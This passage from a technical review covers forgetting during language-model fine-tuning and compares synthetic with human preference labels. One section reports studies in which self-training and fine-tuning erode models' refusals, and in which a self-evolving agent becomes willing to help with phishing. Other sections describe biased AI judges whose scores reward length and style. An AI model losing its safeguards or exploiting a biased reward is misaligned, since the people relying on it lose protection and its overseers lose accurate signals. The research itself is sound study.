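Luck causes some of these changes, because the tests are multiple choice. If a model guesses evenly among $k$ options whenever it doesn't know the answer, there is one lucky guess for every $k-1$ unlucky ones. A model with accuracy $a$ therefore gets $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of the questions right by luck. Multiplying this share by the error rate after training gives the forgetting to expect from chance, which the corrected measure subtracts:

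$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(F - \frac{1 - a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1 - a_{\text{post}}),\; 0\right)$$

In the example, with four options per question, the model got about 6.7 of its 80 correct answers by luck. About 1.3 of those would turn wrong by chance, which leaves a corrected figure of 10.7%.

The correction assumes that guesses before and after training are independent, and it can be too small. For example, if a model knows 40 of 100 answers and guesses again at the same other 60 in each run, about 11 answers would change from right to wrong between two runs without any training, but the formula would subtract fewer than 7. Small differences between models therefore mean little.

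The researchers applied the measure to almost 30 combinations of model and training stage, using 12 public benchmarks. In the table, a base model has learned only to predict text, and instruction tuning turns it into an assistant.

| Training stage | Models | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or mathematics | Qwen2.5-Coder, Qwen2.5-Math | 6.4–12.9% | 4.2–6.3% |
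| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Coder, Llama 3.1 | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 distillations, Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | 5.4–21.4% | 6.7–15.4% |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1, LIMO | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | OpenThinker, OpenMath2, Nemotron code models, INTELLECT-2 | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

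Instruction tuning is the stage closest to alignment as InstructGPT's developers practised it. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it turned 10.8% of answers from right to wrong and 11.4% from wrong to right, so the average score would barely change. Gains were largest in mathematics and losses in "culture", at 25.3%, although that group contains only two tests, one about sport and one about choosing films. Larger models tended to forget less. In the Qwen2.5 family, forgetting after instruction tuning fell from 8.5% at 3 billion parameters to 6.7% at 32 billion.

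Training on a narrow subject caused the most forgetting. OpenMath2 lost 28.8% of all answers, more than half of those the original model got right by the corrected measure. INTELLECT-2 lost only 1.3%, but it gained only 1.4%, and the researchers suspect its training barely changed it.

Some of this forgetting affected the format of answers. The Nemotron code models sometimes wrapped their answers in Python code, or answered with a number when the test asked for a letter. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct sometimes produced stray text in several languages. These models may still have had the knowledge. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan argued in 2024 that fine-tuning mostly skews how a model infers which task it has been given, and that a carefully chosen prompt can restore a lost ability. A user who doesn't know that prompt still can't use the ability.

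### Why a model forgets less when it learns from its own answers

The amount of forgetting also depends on the training method. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared SFT with reinforcement learning in four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks:

- following instructions with constraints that a program can check (IFEval)
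- answering MMLU exam questions
- combining a list of numbers into an equation that gives a target value (Countdown)

They then tested the model on the tasks it had not trained on, as well as on competition mathematics and two sets of safety prompts.

The SFT models were trained to imitate answers from a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The reinforcement learning models were trained with GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt from the model being trained and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Correct answers received a reward of 1 and incorrect answers 0. The table gives the results for the two larger models in percentage points. A negative loss means the model improved on the other tests.

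| Model and task | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: loss elsewhere | RL: gain on the task | RL: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, exam questions | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, exam questions | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

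SFT on Countdown puzzles also damaged the Llama model's performance in ordinary chat. Before training, the model won 41.6% of comparisons against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of conversational answers. It won none after SFT, but 42.0% after reinforcement learning on the same puzzles.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy data, which are answers sampled from the current version of the model being trained. SFT trains the model to imitate answers from another source, even if the model would rarely write them itself. The loss on an answer is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it, so an answer the model would give 40% of the time has a loss of 0.9, and one it would give once in 10,000 attempts has a loss of 9.2. Fitting unlikely answers takes large changes to the parameters, and these changes affect other tasks too.

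Reinforcement learning only reweights answers that the policy already gives. Under the formula for the optimal policy in RLHF, two answers with the same reward keep their original ratio. Suppose a model solves a puzzle with method A three times as often as with method B, and both are correct. The optimal policy keeps that three-to-one ratio, whereas SFT on answers from a teacher that always uses method C would push the use of both towards zero.

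The finding that SFT forgets more than reinforcement learning surprised researchers, because the usual comparison of their objectives suggests the opposite. SFT minimises $\mathrm{KL}[\pi^* \| \pi_\theta]$, where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. This heavily penalises a policy for missing anything the target distribution includes. Reinforcement learning minimises $\mathrm{KL}[\pi_\theta \| \pi^*]$, which lets the policy concentrate on one peak and ignore the rest. However, SFT's penalty applies only to behaviour in the training data, and data for a new task contain little of the old behaviour.

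The researchers explored this in a simulation that used bell curves in place of language models. One peak of the target represented old knowledge and another represented the new task. When the policy was a single bell curve, the whole curve had to move towards the new task. It lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak under SFT and slightly more, 0.70, under reinforcement learning. When the policy had two peaks, reinforcement learning moved one to the new task and left the old one almost intact, while under SFT the policy lost 0.12 of the overlap. A language model that can do many things is more like the policy with two peaks. Reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when the new task lay far from anything the policy already did, which probably applies to language models too.

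Further experiments tested other explanations. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models trained on instructions. Replacing GRPO with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group, slowed learning but generally kept forgetting low. This is evidence against the claim by Lai and colleagues (2025) that GRPO-style comparison is what limits forgetting. Lowering the SFT learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model then did not reach the same performance on the new task, even with more passes over the data.

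The advantage of reinforcement learning may be smaller outside such narrow training. Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting from both methods in released reasoning models. QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained mainly with reinforcement learning, lost 5.4% of its answers, while a model that DeepSeek built from the same Qwen base by SFT on outside answers lost 6.0%. This isn't a controlled comparison because the developers used different data, but both datasets were probably much broader than a set of number puzzles. Forgetting can also occur with on-policy training, since InstructGPT's alignment tax arose during reinforcement learning. InstructGPT's rewards came from a learned reward model, whereas Chen and colleagues used only rewards that a program could check.

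### The dispute over KL divergence

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT and stressed the value of on-policy data. Mostly from experiments on synthetic tasks, they proposed a more general rule that reinforcement learning favours solutions close to the initial policy $\pi_0$, and that the distance $\mathrm{KL}[\pi_0 \| \pi_\theta]$ to the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ indicates how much the model has forgotten.

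Chen and colleagues tested the rule on their own models, estimating the divergence from 100 evaluation examples per task. Reinforcement learning did produce the smallest divergences and the least forgetting. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a linear relationship would explain only about 27% of the variation in forgetting.

Divergence predicted forgetting poorly among the SFT models. For the smallest Llama model, SFT on teacher answers to Countdown gave a divergence of 1,255 and a loss of 24.2 points, while SFT on instructions gave a divergence of 61 and a loss of 26.2 points. Some of this mismatch comes from comparing different tasks, but exceptions also appeared within a task. When the smallest Qwen model trained on exam questions, a run with a divergence of 3.0 lost 14.0 points on other tests, while a run with a divergence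 of 9.2 lost 11.9.

The two groups agree that on-policy training helps, but disagree about whether KL divergence alone can summarise its effect. The evidence supports using KL divergence as a rough warning sign of forgetting, especially when comparing reinforcement learning with SFT, but not using it to choose between two sets of example answers.

### Who wrote the answers and who labelled them

In all these comparisons, for both SFT and reinforcement learning, the same kind of program determined which answers were correct, so the source of the labels was constant. The experiments varied the source of the answers and how recently they were written.

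Training a model on answers it had written earlier did not always reduce forgetting. In Self-SFT, Chen and colleagues had the initial model answer every prompt five times, kept the correct answers and trained the model on them for two passes. In the two smallest models, this caused less forgetting than training on a teacher's answers in three of six cases and more in the other three. For the smallest Llama model, it reduced forgetting from 26.2 points to 6.9 after training on instructions but increased it from 28.9 to 34.6 after training on exam questions. Because the answers stayed fixed while the policy changed, they matched it only at the start.

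Generating fresh answers before each pass worked better. Two Qwen models trained this way matched or exceeded the teacher-trained models on the new task, with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from a reinforcement learning run worked nearly as well as reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore get much of the benefit without generating new answers at every step.

It follows that the origin of the answers may matter more for forgetting than who labelled them:

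- If a stronger model replaces the contractors who write example answers, one outside writer replaces another, and forgetting need not change much.
- If fresh answers from the model in training replace the contractors' answers, forgetting may fall.
- If a judge model replaces human raters but compares the same answers, this mechanism predicts no change, unless the judge rewards something very different.

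These are inferences, because none of the experiments included answers written by people. They would fit a case in the next section, where small amounts of human data lowered a model's score.

A developer who uses on-policy data to prevent forgetting still has to watch for model collapse, because a program that checks the model's answers can't restore a rare answer the model has stopped giving.

### A search model trained on synthetic tasks

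*When Synthetic Data Hurts* (Murtaza, Nie et al., 2026) reports forgetting in a model trained on mostly synthetic labels. At the insurer Manulife, the researchers trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to help AI agents find "skills", which are short written procedures for jobs such as analysing fraud or debugging an app. The model turns a task description and each of 34,396 skills into lists of numbers, then ranks the skills by how closely they match the task.

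Of the 13,271 training examples in the main experiment, 157 came directly from real trials. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the rest, either by rephrasing real tasks or by inventing tasks to fit chosen skills, and GPT-5.5 filtered them. The researchers measured recall, the share of correct skills that appeared among the model's top ten. Recall rose from 0.534 to 0.577 on 2,414 synthetic test tasks but fell from 0.850 to 0.650 on ten real tasks from a separate benchmark.

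Ten tasks are very few, but the same training also lowered performance on six larger public search datasets, so the forgetting was probably real. It is less clear that synthetic labels caused it, because the researchers did not train on an equally large set of real labels with the same settings, and gentler settings avoided the loss on the same synthetic data. A separate experiment with another synthetic dataset tested this more directly. On 75 real tasks, recall was 0.604 before training, 0.607 after training on real data alone, and 0.586 when synthetic data was added.

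The study's setting also differs greatly from alignment, because a search model writes no answers and its labels identify useful documents instead of desired behaviour. Even the "real" labels came mostly from software tests of whether an agent had completed a task with a given skill, not from human judgement. The study shows that a better score on synthetic test data can accompany a worse score on real tasks, which also applies to alignment. It doesn't show how much forgetting synthetic preference labels would cause in a language model.

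### Safe behaviour can be forgotten too

Models also learn to refuse harmful requests in earlier training, and later training can weaken this habit. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data was enough to weaken a model's safety training (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*). Later work by the same group suggested that safety training can be "shallow", so that optimising for other abilities easily overwrites it.

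Synthetic data can have the same effect without containing anything harmful. Shao, Ren and colleagues (*Your Agent May Misevolve*, 2025) examined models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which one model invents coding problems and solves them while a Python program checks the results. The table shows safety before and after this self-training. The first three result columns give the share of harmful requests that the model answered safely, and the last gives how often it refused to write malicious code.

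| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | Refused malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Base, 7B | 64.0 → 59.5% | 59.0 → 56.3% | 75.4 → 69.2% | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5 Base, 14B | 64.8 → 57.0% | 70.3 → 58.7% | 78.2 → 70.8% | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7B | 70.5 → 63.5% | 70.0 → 59.3% | 82.1 → 72.7% | 31.3 → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14B | 66.5 → 60.8% | 55.3 → 45.0% | 73.4 → 67.7% | 32.5 → 5.0% |

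HarmBench has only 400 requests, so a single drop of four or five points there could be due to chance. But every figure fell, including those on SALAD-Bench, which has more than 21,000 requests. When the researchers repeated the training and tested every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

The refusal figures look the most dramatic. The smaller Coder model refused 50 of 160 requests for malicious code before self-training and one afterwards. However, these figures don't measure how much working malware the models could produce, because a model that tries to comply but writes useless code also counts as not refusing. The Base models had not been through the usual safety training, so for them the experiment shows the loss of a weak tendency towards safe answers rather than the failure of a finished safety system.

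An experiment with a trained assistant is closer to the alignment problem. SEAgent is a computer-use agent that learns from tasks based on its recent failures. After this training, it completed 55.3% of risky test tasks unsafely, up from 39.5%. For phishing websites, the share rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. In one example, the original agent refused to insert a frightening picture into a video meant to scare viewers, but after training it complied.

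The agent's success rate on ordinary word-processing tasks also rose from 4.4% to 31.8%, so part of the increase in unsafe completions may come from its greater ability to finish tasks of any kind. That ability can't explain the lost refusals, and a separate measure of whether the agent intended to do something unsafe, judged by GPT-4o, also worsened in most categories.

Shao and colleagues then tested whether the training method mattered. They ran SFT on the original 7B Coder model, using the correctly solved problems from its self-play. Its safety score on HarmBench fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after reinforcement learning. The researchers found no harmful content in the data, so they attribute the decline mainly to pressure to improve at the task. The result also fits the on-policy explanation, because the saved answers came from versions of the model other than the one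 being trained.

Deployed agents can lose safe behaviour without forgetting it. In one experiment, a coding agent's refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4% after it gathered written notes from past tasks. Its parameters hadn't changed, so deleting the notes would restore the original behaviour.

### Replaying old data

The most direct remedy is replay, also called rehearsal, in which developers mix examples of the old tasks into the new training data. OpenAI did this with InstructGPT by adding text prediction to its reinforcement learning. This recovered much of the lost performance on older benchmarks, and more than a stronger KL penalty did, but some gaps remained.

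Replay requires the old data, which developers of open-weight models seldom publish. Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, therefore had the model produce a substitute. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn 100,000 times, and each time the model continued with a plausible user request. Llama, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct each wrote three answers to every request and scored all nine, and the researchers kept the best one.

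They mixed this material with medical questions and answers, which made up 17% of the training set. The table shows the average score on four general benchmarks after fine-tuning.

| Rehearsal data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 39.00 |
| Eight public datasets, tested one at a time | 35.91–38.81 |
| Llama's own requests, one Llama answer each | 38.81 |
| Llama's own requests, best of three Llama answers | 39.06 |
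| Llama's own requests, best of nine answers from three models | 39.21 |

Most of the benefit came from the requests. Even when each request had only one unfiltered Llama answer, the average score matched that of the best public dataset. The two public datasets with requests written by people scored 38.00 and 38.35. Similarity to the model's earlier training seems to have mattered more for preserving old abilities than whether people wrote the requests. Llama's requests included many on coding, mathematics and reasoning, which public collections often lack. Training on the worst public dataset lowered the advanced mathematics score from 23.3 to 15.4, while training on the self-generated data left it at 23.3.

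The differences between the last few rows are too small to rank those methods from one run each. Ding and Wang tested a single model and didn't fine-tune it on the medical data without rehearsal, so it is unknown how much forgetting they prevented. They also don't report medical scores. The learning rate of 10⁻⁶ may have limited forgetting, and perhaps learning, in every run.

### Averaging the weights

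A developer can also average the parameters, or weights, of the model before and after training:

$$\theta_{\text{average}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{pre}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{post}}$$

A larger $\alpha$ keeps more of the old model. Averaging needs no old data or further training. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin et al., 2024) found that averaging gave the best balance between alignment and earlier skills among the methods compared.

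Averaging was less reliable for Harmon and colleagues. It helped OpenThinker-7B slightly, though with moderate forgetting. When they combined Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with its base model, the combined models got 6 to 14% of questions wrong that one of the two original models had answered correctly. When they combined OpenThinker3-7B with the model its developers had started from, the result often repeated words or phrases without reaching an answer.

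The researchers suggest that long reasoning training had moved the weights too far apart to average well. Averaging two good sets of weights works only if performance stays high along the line between them, which is more likely when training has changed the model little. Averaging would therefore suit a short round of preference training better than a long series of stages. Li and colleagues (2025) proposed drawing answers from several recent versions of a model in turn, which avoids combining the weights but requires keeping and running all the versions.

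### KL penalties

Removing the KL penalty from RLHF made little difference to forgetting in most of Chen and colleagues' experiments, even though the penalty seems like it should reduce forgetting.

One reason may be that the penalty covers only the prompts in training. A model trained on arithmetic puzzles is penalised for changing its answers to puzzles, but not for changing how it responds to requests for poems. The penalty also averages over the new policy's answers, so dropping old ones adds little to it. If the reference policy gives two answers equally often and the new policy gives only one of them, the penalty is $\beta \log 2$, or $0.69\beta$. The divergence in the other direction, which *RL's Razor* measures, would be infinite. A penalty over a broad set of prompts should preserve more of the model's earlier behaviour, although these experiments didn't test that.

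### Smaller and low-rank updates

Other remedies limit how much training can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each chosen weight matrix $W$:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, so together they contain 65,536 adjustable numbers. Fewer adjustable numbers don't guarantee less forgetting, because a small correction can have a large effect on the output.

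Murtaza and colleagues combined LoRA with four penalties in their search model. Two penalised changes to the adjustable parameters, and one of these, elastic weight consolidation, gave more weight to parameters that mattered for earlier behaviour. The other two penalised changes to the model's outputs, one to the numbers that represent each skill and the other to the ranking of skills. With all four, recall on the ten outside tasks stayed at 0.850, and recall on synthetic tasks rose to about 0.61, higher than in the runs that caused forgetting.

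These runs also used a lower rank, a learning rate one quarter as high and corrections to fewer parts of the network. These gentler settings probably account for most of the reduction in forgetting, since the four penalties gave almost identical results and varying the strength of one of them made little difference. The researchers consider rank the main factor, but a low rank alone may not be enough, because among the runs that caused forgetting, rank 32 had slightly better recall on the outside tasks than rank 16 (0.700 against 0.650).

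### Repairing safety afterwards

When forgetting affects safety, developers can retrain the lost behaviour after the other training. Shao and colleagues applied DPO to one of their self-trained models, using 1,000 preference pairs from an existing safety dataset. The share of safe responses on HarmBench rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still short of the original 64.0%. They didn't report whether the DPO step reduced the coding and mathematical skill that self-training had added. They note that it brings human supervision back into a process designed to run without it.

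## Replacing human labels once

In the simplest substitution, a developer trains a model once on synthetic labels instead of human ones. With only one round of training, errors can't build up the way they do in model collapse. The outcome depends on how often the synthetic labels are wrong and whether the errors are all biased in the same direction.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$, and a careless labeller flips each label with probability $e$. A wins in the recorded data if raters prefer it and the label survives, or if they prefer B and the label flips. Its recorded share is therefore

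$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $e = 0.2$, A's share falls to 0.62. A still has the majority, as it would at any error rate below 50%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49, and a developer needs about three times as many labels to detect the preference reliably. If each synthetic label costs a hundredth as much as a human one, the larger synthetic set still costs only about 3% as much as the human set.

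More labels don't help if the error is systematic. For example, if a judge adds one point to the score of the longer answer, and that answer deserves half a point less than the shorter one, the judge scores it half a point higher. Raters would choose the longer answer 38% of the time, but the judge chooses it 62% of the time. A majority of 11 such labels favours the worse answer 80% of the time, and a majority of 101 does so more than 99% of the time. Training then magnifies the mistake. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy under the true scores writes the shorter answer 148 times as often as the longer one, while the optimal policy under the judge's scores does the reverse.

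The bias reverses only close comparisons, so a longer answer that is 1.5 points worse still loses. A biased judge can therefore agree with people on most pairs, and its agreement rate doesn't distinguish random errors from systematic ones.

The same distinction determines when cheap labels are worth having. Each batch of labels gives an estimate of how to change the model's parameters. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of that estimate for one human label and $\sigma_f^2$ the variance for one synthetic label. Let $B$ be the distance between the changes that unlimited human labels and unlimited synthetic labels would recommend. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, derive a general formula for the expected squared error. In its two simplest cases, with $n$ human labels or $N$ synthetic ones, it becomes

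$$E_{\text{human}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n} \qquad\qquad E_{\text{synthetic}} = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + B^2$$

If both variances are 1 and $B^2 = 0.01$, then 25 synthetic labels are as good as 20 human ones, but no number of synthetic labels can match more than 100 human ones. Synthetic labels are therefore better only while human labels are scarce. The floor of $B^2$ resembles the one Dohmatob and colleagues found for a mixture containing labels from a wrong rule.

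### Measured biases

Many AI judges favour an answer because of its position. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues asked three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model to choose between two summaries, then swapped the order and asked again. The largest model chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, the middle one in 21% and the smallest in 56%. When this happened, the largest model nearly always chose the first summary, while the other two nearly always chose the second.

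Position bias is easy to neutralise because the order of two answers has nothing to do with their quality. Shuffling the order turns the bias into random error, and averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, largely cancels it. Length and style biases are harder to deal with because length and style are part of the answers themselves.

The RM-Bench test measures reward models' bias towards style by pairing a better answer with a worse one and varying how elaborately each is written. The table shows how often three reward models chose the better answer, as reported in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

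| Reward model | Better answer is more elaborate | Same style | Worse answer is more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

The 27-billion-parameter model did worse than chance when the worse answer was more elaborate. Better training data greatly reduced this problem in a much smaller model, so a strong style bias is not inevitable.

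Human labels can teach a model habits similar to those it learns from AI labels, such as writing longer summaries. In Lee and colleagues' summarization experiment, the starting model's summaries averaged 132 characters. Training on human labels raised the average to 161, and training on AI labels raised it to 164. Human evaluators preferred the longer summaries. Adjusting for length cut the win rate over the starting model from 73% to 61% for human labels and from 71% to 59% for AI labels.

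Model judges may also prefer their own style. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) compared model judges with human voters. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. But GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers considered their data too limited to establish a general bias. These models are long out of date, so the figures are weak evidence of the size of the effect today.

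A judge can also match the preferences of one group and miss those of another. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) had five models of up to 14 billion parameters label three preference datasets. The largest matched 90% of the labels in Nectar and 71% of those in UltraFeedback, two datasets whose original labels also came from models. On HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from people, all five scored between 47 and 51%, no better than chance. Human annotators agree with one another only about 63% of the time on HH-RLHF, but that noise doesn't explain a score of 50%. The design of the task may have contributed, since the largest version of PaLM 2 scored 69% on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data and 72% on the harmlessness part when Lee and colleagues gave it a separate prompt for each.

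Galatolo and Beloucif also compared models' average internal activations for chosen and rejected answers, using preferences from a culturally diverse group of raters. The averages differed clearly in a pretrained model, but the difference shrank or disappeared after the usual alignment training. The researchers conclude that aligned models are poor judges for people whose preferences differ from those in the alignment data. That is plausible, but activations are only indirect evidence of how a model would judge.

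Keeping only the labels on which several LLM judges agree removes some random error, but it can't remove a bias the judges share. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, unanimous labels matched the human consensus in 77.4% of pairs, compared with 57.9% for split decisions. The check covered only 50 pairs of each kind.

### The same answers with different labels

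The cleanest way to test replacing human labels is to change only the labels and keep the prompts and answers the same. Lee and colleagues did this in 2023 with one dataset of summaries and two of dialogue. They trained one reward model on the original human choices and another on choices by the largest PaLM 2 model, then used each to train a policy based on the smallest PaLM 2 model. Three people judged each comparison of the results.

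| Measure | Task | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate over the starting model | Summarization | 73% | 71% |
| Win rate over the starting model | Helpful dialogue | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless answers (starting model: 64%) | Harmless dialogue | 76% | 88% |
| Reward model's accuracy on new human choices | Summarization | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Reward model's accuracy on new human choices | Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% |
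| Reward model's accuracy on new human choices | Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% |

In direct comparisons on summarization and helpful dialogue, people liked the policy trained on AI labels as much as the one trained on human labels. The AI-label policy gave harmless answers more often, but this measure ignores usefulness, so a policy could score higher by refusing more requests.

The reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately, but the resulting policies were just as good. Random errors could explain this, since they weaken preferences without reversing them. In another experiment that fits this explanation, the smallest PaLM 2 agreed with human labels on 62.7% of summary pairs, but people preferred the policy trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time. The researchers averaged its preferences over both orders of each pair, so many of its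 position-driven choices probably became labels close to 50:50, which provide little information but don't strongly favor the wrong summary.

Agreement with human labels is an imperfect measure of a judge's usefulness. When Lee and colleagues compared two prompts for the judge, the simpler prompt produced a reward model that predicted human choices better (77.9% against 74.2%), but evaluators preferred the other prompt's policy 59% of the time. The largest PaLM 2's best agreement rate on summaries, 78%, also overstates how well it matched human judgment. The researchers compared it with 73–77% agreement among people, but they tested the model only on pairs where the human annotator was confident.

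Combining human and AI labels for summarization did not improve results. The resulting policy beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance. An AI label cost an estimated $0.06 and a human label $0.67, so equal quality was already a strong argument for replacing human labels with AI ones. The models are now old, but few later studies have both isolated the effect of the labels this well and used human evaluators.

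### The last tenth of the human data

A developer can also replace only part of the human data. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, tested this on eight datasets, four for checking claims against a text and four for answering questions about one. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo real texts and a few human-written examples, and it generated new claims with verdicts or new questions with answers. They kept the training set the same size, raised the synthetic share step by step, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each mixture. They tested every model on human-written examples.

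On almost every dataset, replacing up to 90% of the human examples lowered performance only slightly. Replacing the last 10% often lowered it more than replacing the first 90%. A model trained on 125 human and 4,875 synthetic examples reliably outperformed one trained on 5,000 synthetic examples.

The drop at the end is sharper than the theory of mixtures predicts. In Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, the error floor is proportional to the square of the synthetic share. Cutting that share from 100% to 97.5% should lower the floor by only 5%, and cutting it to 90% should lower it by 19%. But the theory assumes that real and synthetic inputs look alike. In this experiment, the synthetic questions were longer than the human ones and copied more wording from the source text. A network could learn to handle human-looking questions from a few human examples without unlearning what it had learned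 from the synthetic ones.

Some of the benefit of human examples could have come from quirks that a dataset's training and test sets share. To check, Ashok and May trained models on some fact-checking datasets and tested them on another. A larger synthetic share still lowered accuracy, so the human examples had taught the models something more general.

These tasks have correct answers and involve no preferences. For preferences, work by Galatolo and Beloucif suggests that a small set of human labels can be more useful if it guides the synthetic labels. They used 500 human-labelled pairs from HH-RLHF to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, and then used the probe to label up to 50,000 more pairs. DPO on the probe's labels beat DPO on the 500 human labels alone in four of five models. Training on 50,000 probe labels worked about as well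 as training on somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels.

The probe's labels matched the human ones only 57 to 62% of the time, which would be poor for a judge. But the probe had learned from the same group of people whose preferences the researchers wanted to reproduce, so its mistakes may have been mostly random. Label smoothing, a DPO setting that allows for some flipped labels, also helped. In the smallest model, the probe version lost 63% of comparisons against a version trained on all the original labels, and strong smoothing reduced this to 33%. An LLM judged most of these comparisons, but four people who checked 250 pairs found a similar pattern.

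### Human labels made with and without tools

Human labels also differ in quality, depending on how people make them. Liu and colleagues measured this while building a very large preference dataset for reward models. They started with a reward model trained on a small, filtered set, then added existing preference pairs that either LLMs or people had checked. Checking by a vote of several LLMs improved the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while human checking improved it by 2.3. Showing the LLMs similar pairs that people had already labelled increased the gain from LLM checking by 0.9 points.

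A separate experiment varied what the human annotators had to work with.

| What annotators could use | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reward model, no new labels | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and both answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also LLM-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also a detailed protocol, search engines and LLM assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

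About two-thirds of the gain came with the protocol and tools. Annotators had to check facts with a search engine and run code with an LLM, but they made the final decision themselves. The gain of 0.4 points from unaided human judgement may not be real, because the three groups of training pairs already differed by up to 0.6 points in a preliminary check.

The human labels may therefore have been better largely because people gathered information before deciding. A model judge might also improve with the same search engine and code tools, but the researchers didn't test this. They also suggest that their LLM judges may have been too weak, and judges have improved since 2025. The experiment is good evidence that a carefully checked label is better than a quick opinion, but weaker evidence that the label must come from a person.

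### Equal budgets

The main reason for using synthetic labels is their low price, which a comparison of equal numbers of human and synthetic labels ignores. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared them at equal cost. An 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model wrote whole conversations, including the user's side, and two candidate answers for the last turn. Qwen-3-32B then judged each pair 32 times, and the majority decided the label. The human data came from existing datasets, at an assumed cost of $1.30 per pair, estimated from what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers.

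| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summarization pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) on each set, first with SFT on the preferred answers and then with DPO on the pairs. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, compared each trained model's answers with reference answers on 2,048 test prompts.

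Synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget where the researchers tested both. Most of the gain from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars spent, after which the win rate levelled off or fell. On helpfulness, human data beat the best synthetic result only at $13,000, and only for Llama and Qwen, not Olmo. On summarization, human data never reached the best synthetic result. Llama's best win rate there was 0.72 with synthetic data and 0.59 with human data.

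This pattern resembles the error formulas. The synthetic curve quickly approaches a floor, while the human curve keeps falling slowly. The experiment doesn't show where the curves cross on helpfulness, because it included no human budget between $1,000 and $13,000.

At small budgets, the human datasets also allowed very little training. With 76 pairs, batches of 16 and two passes over the data, a model receives about ten updates in each stage. With 769 pairs it receives about 96, and with 98,000 synthetic pairs it receives more than 12,000. The researchers used the same settings throughout, but a developer with only 769 pairs could train for longer or at a higher learning rate. Part of the advantage of synthetic data at low budgets may therefore come from the larger number of updates.

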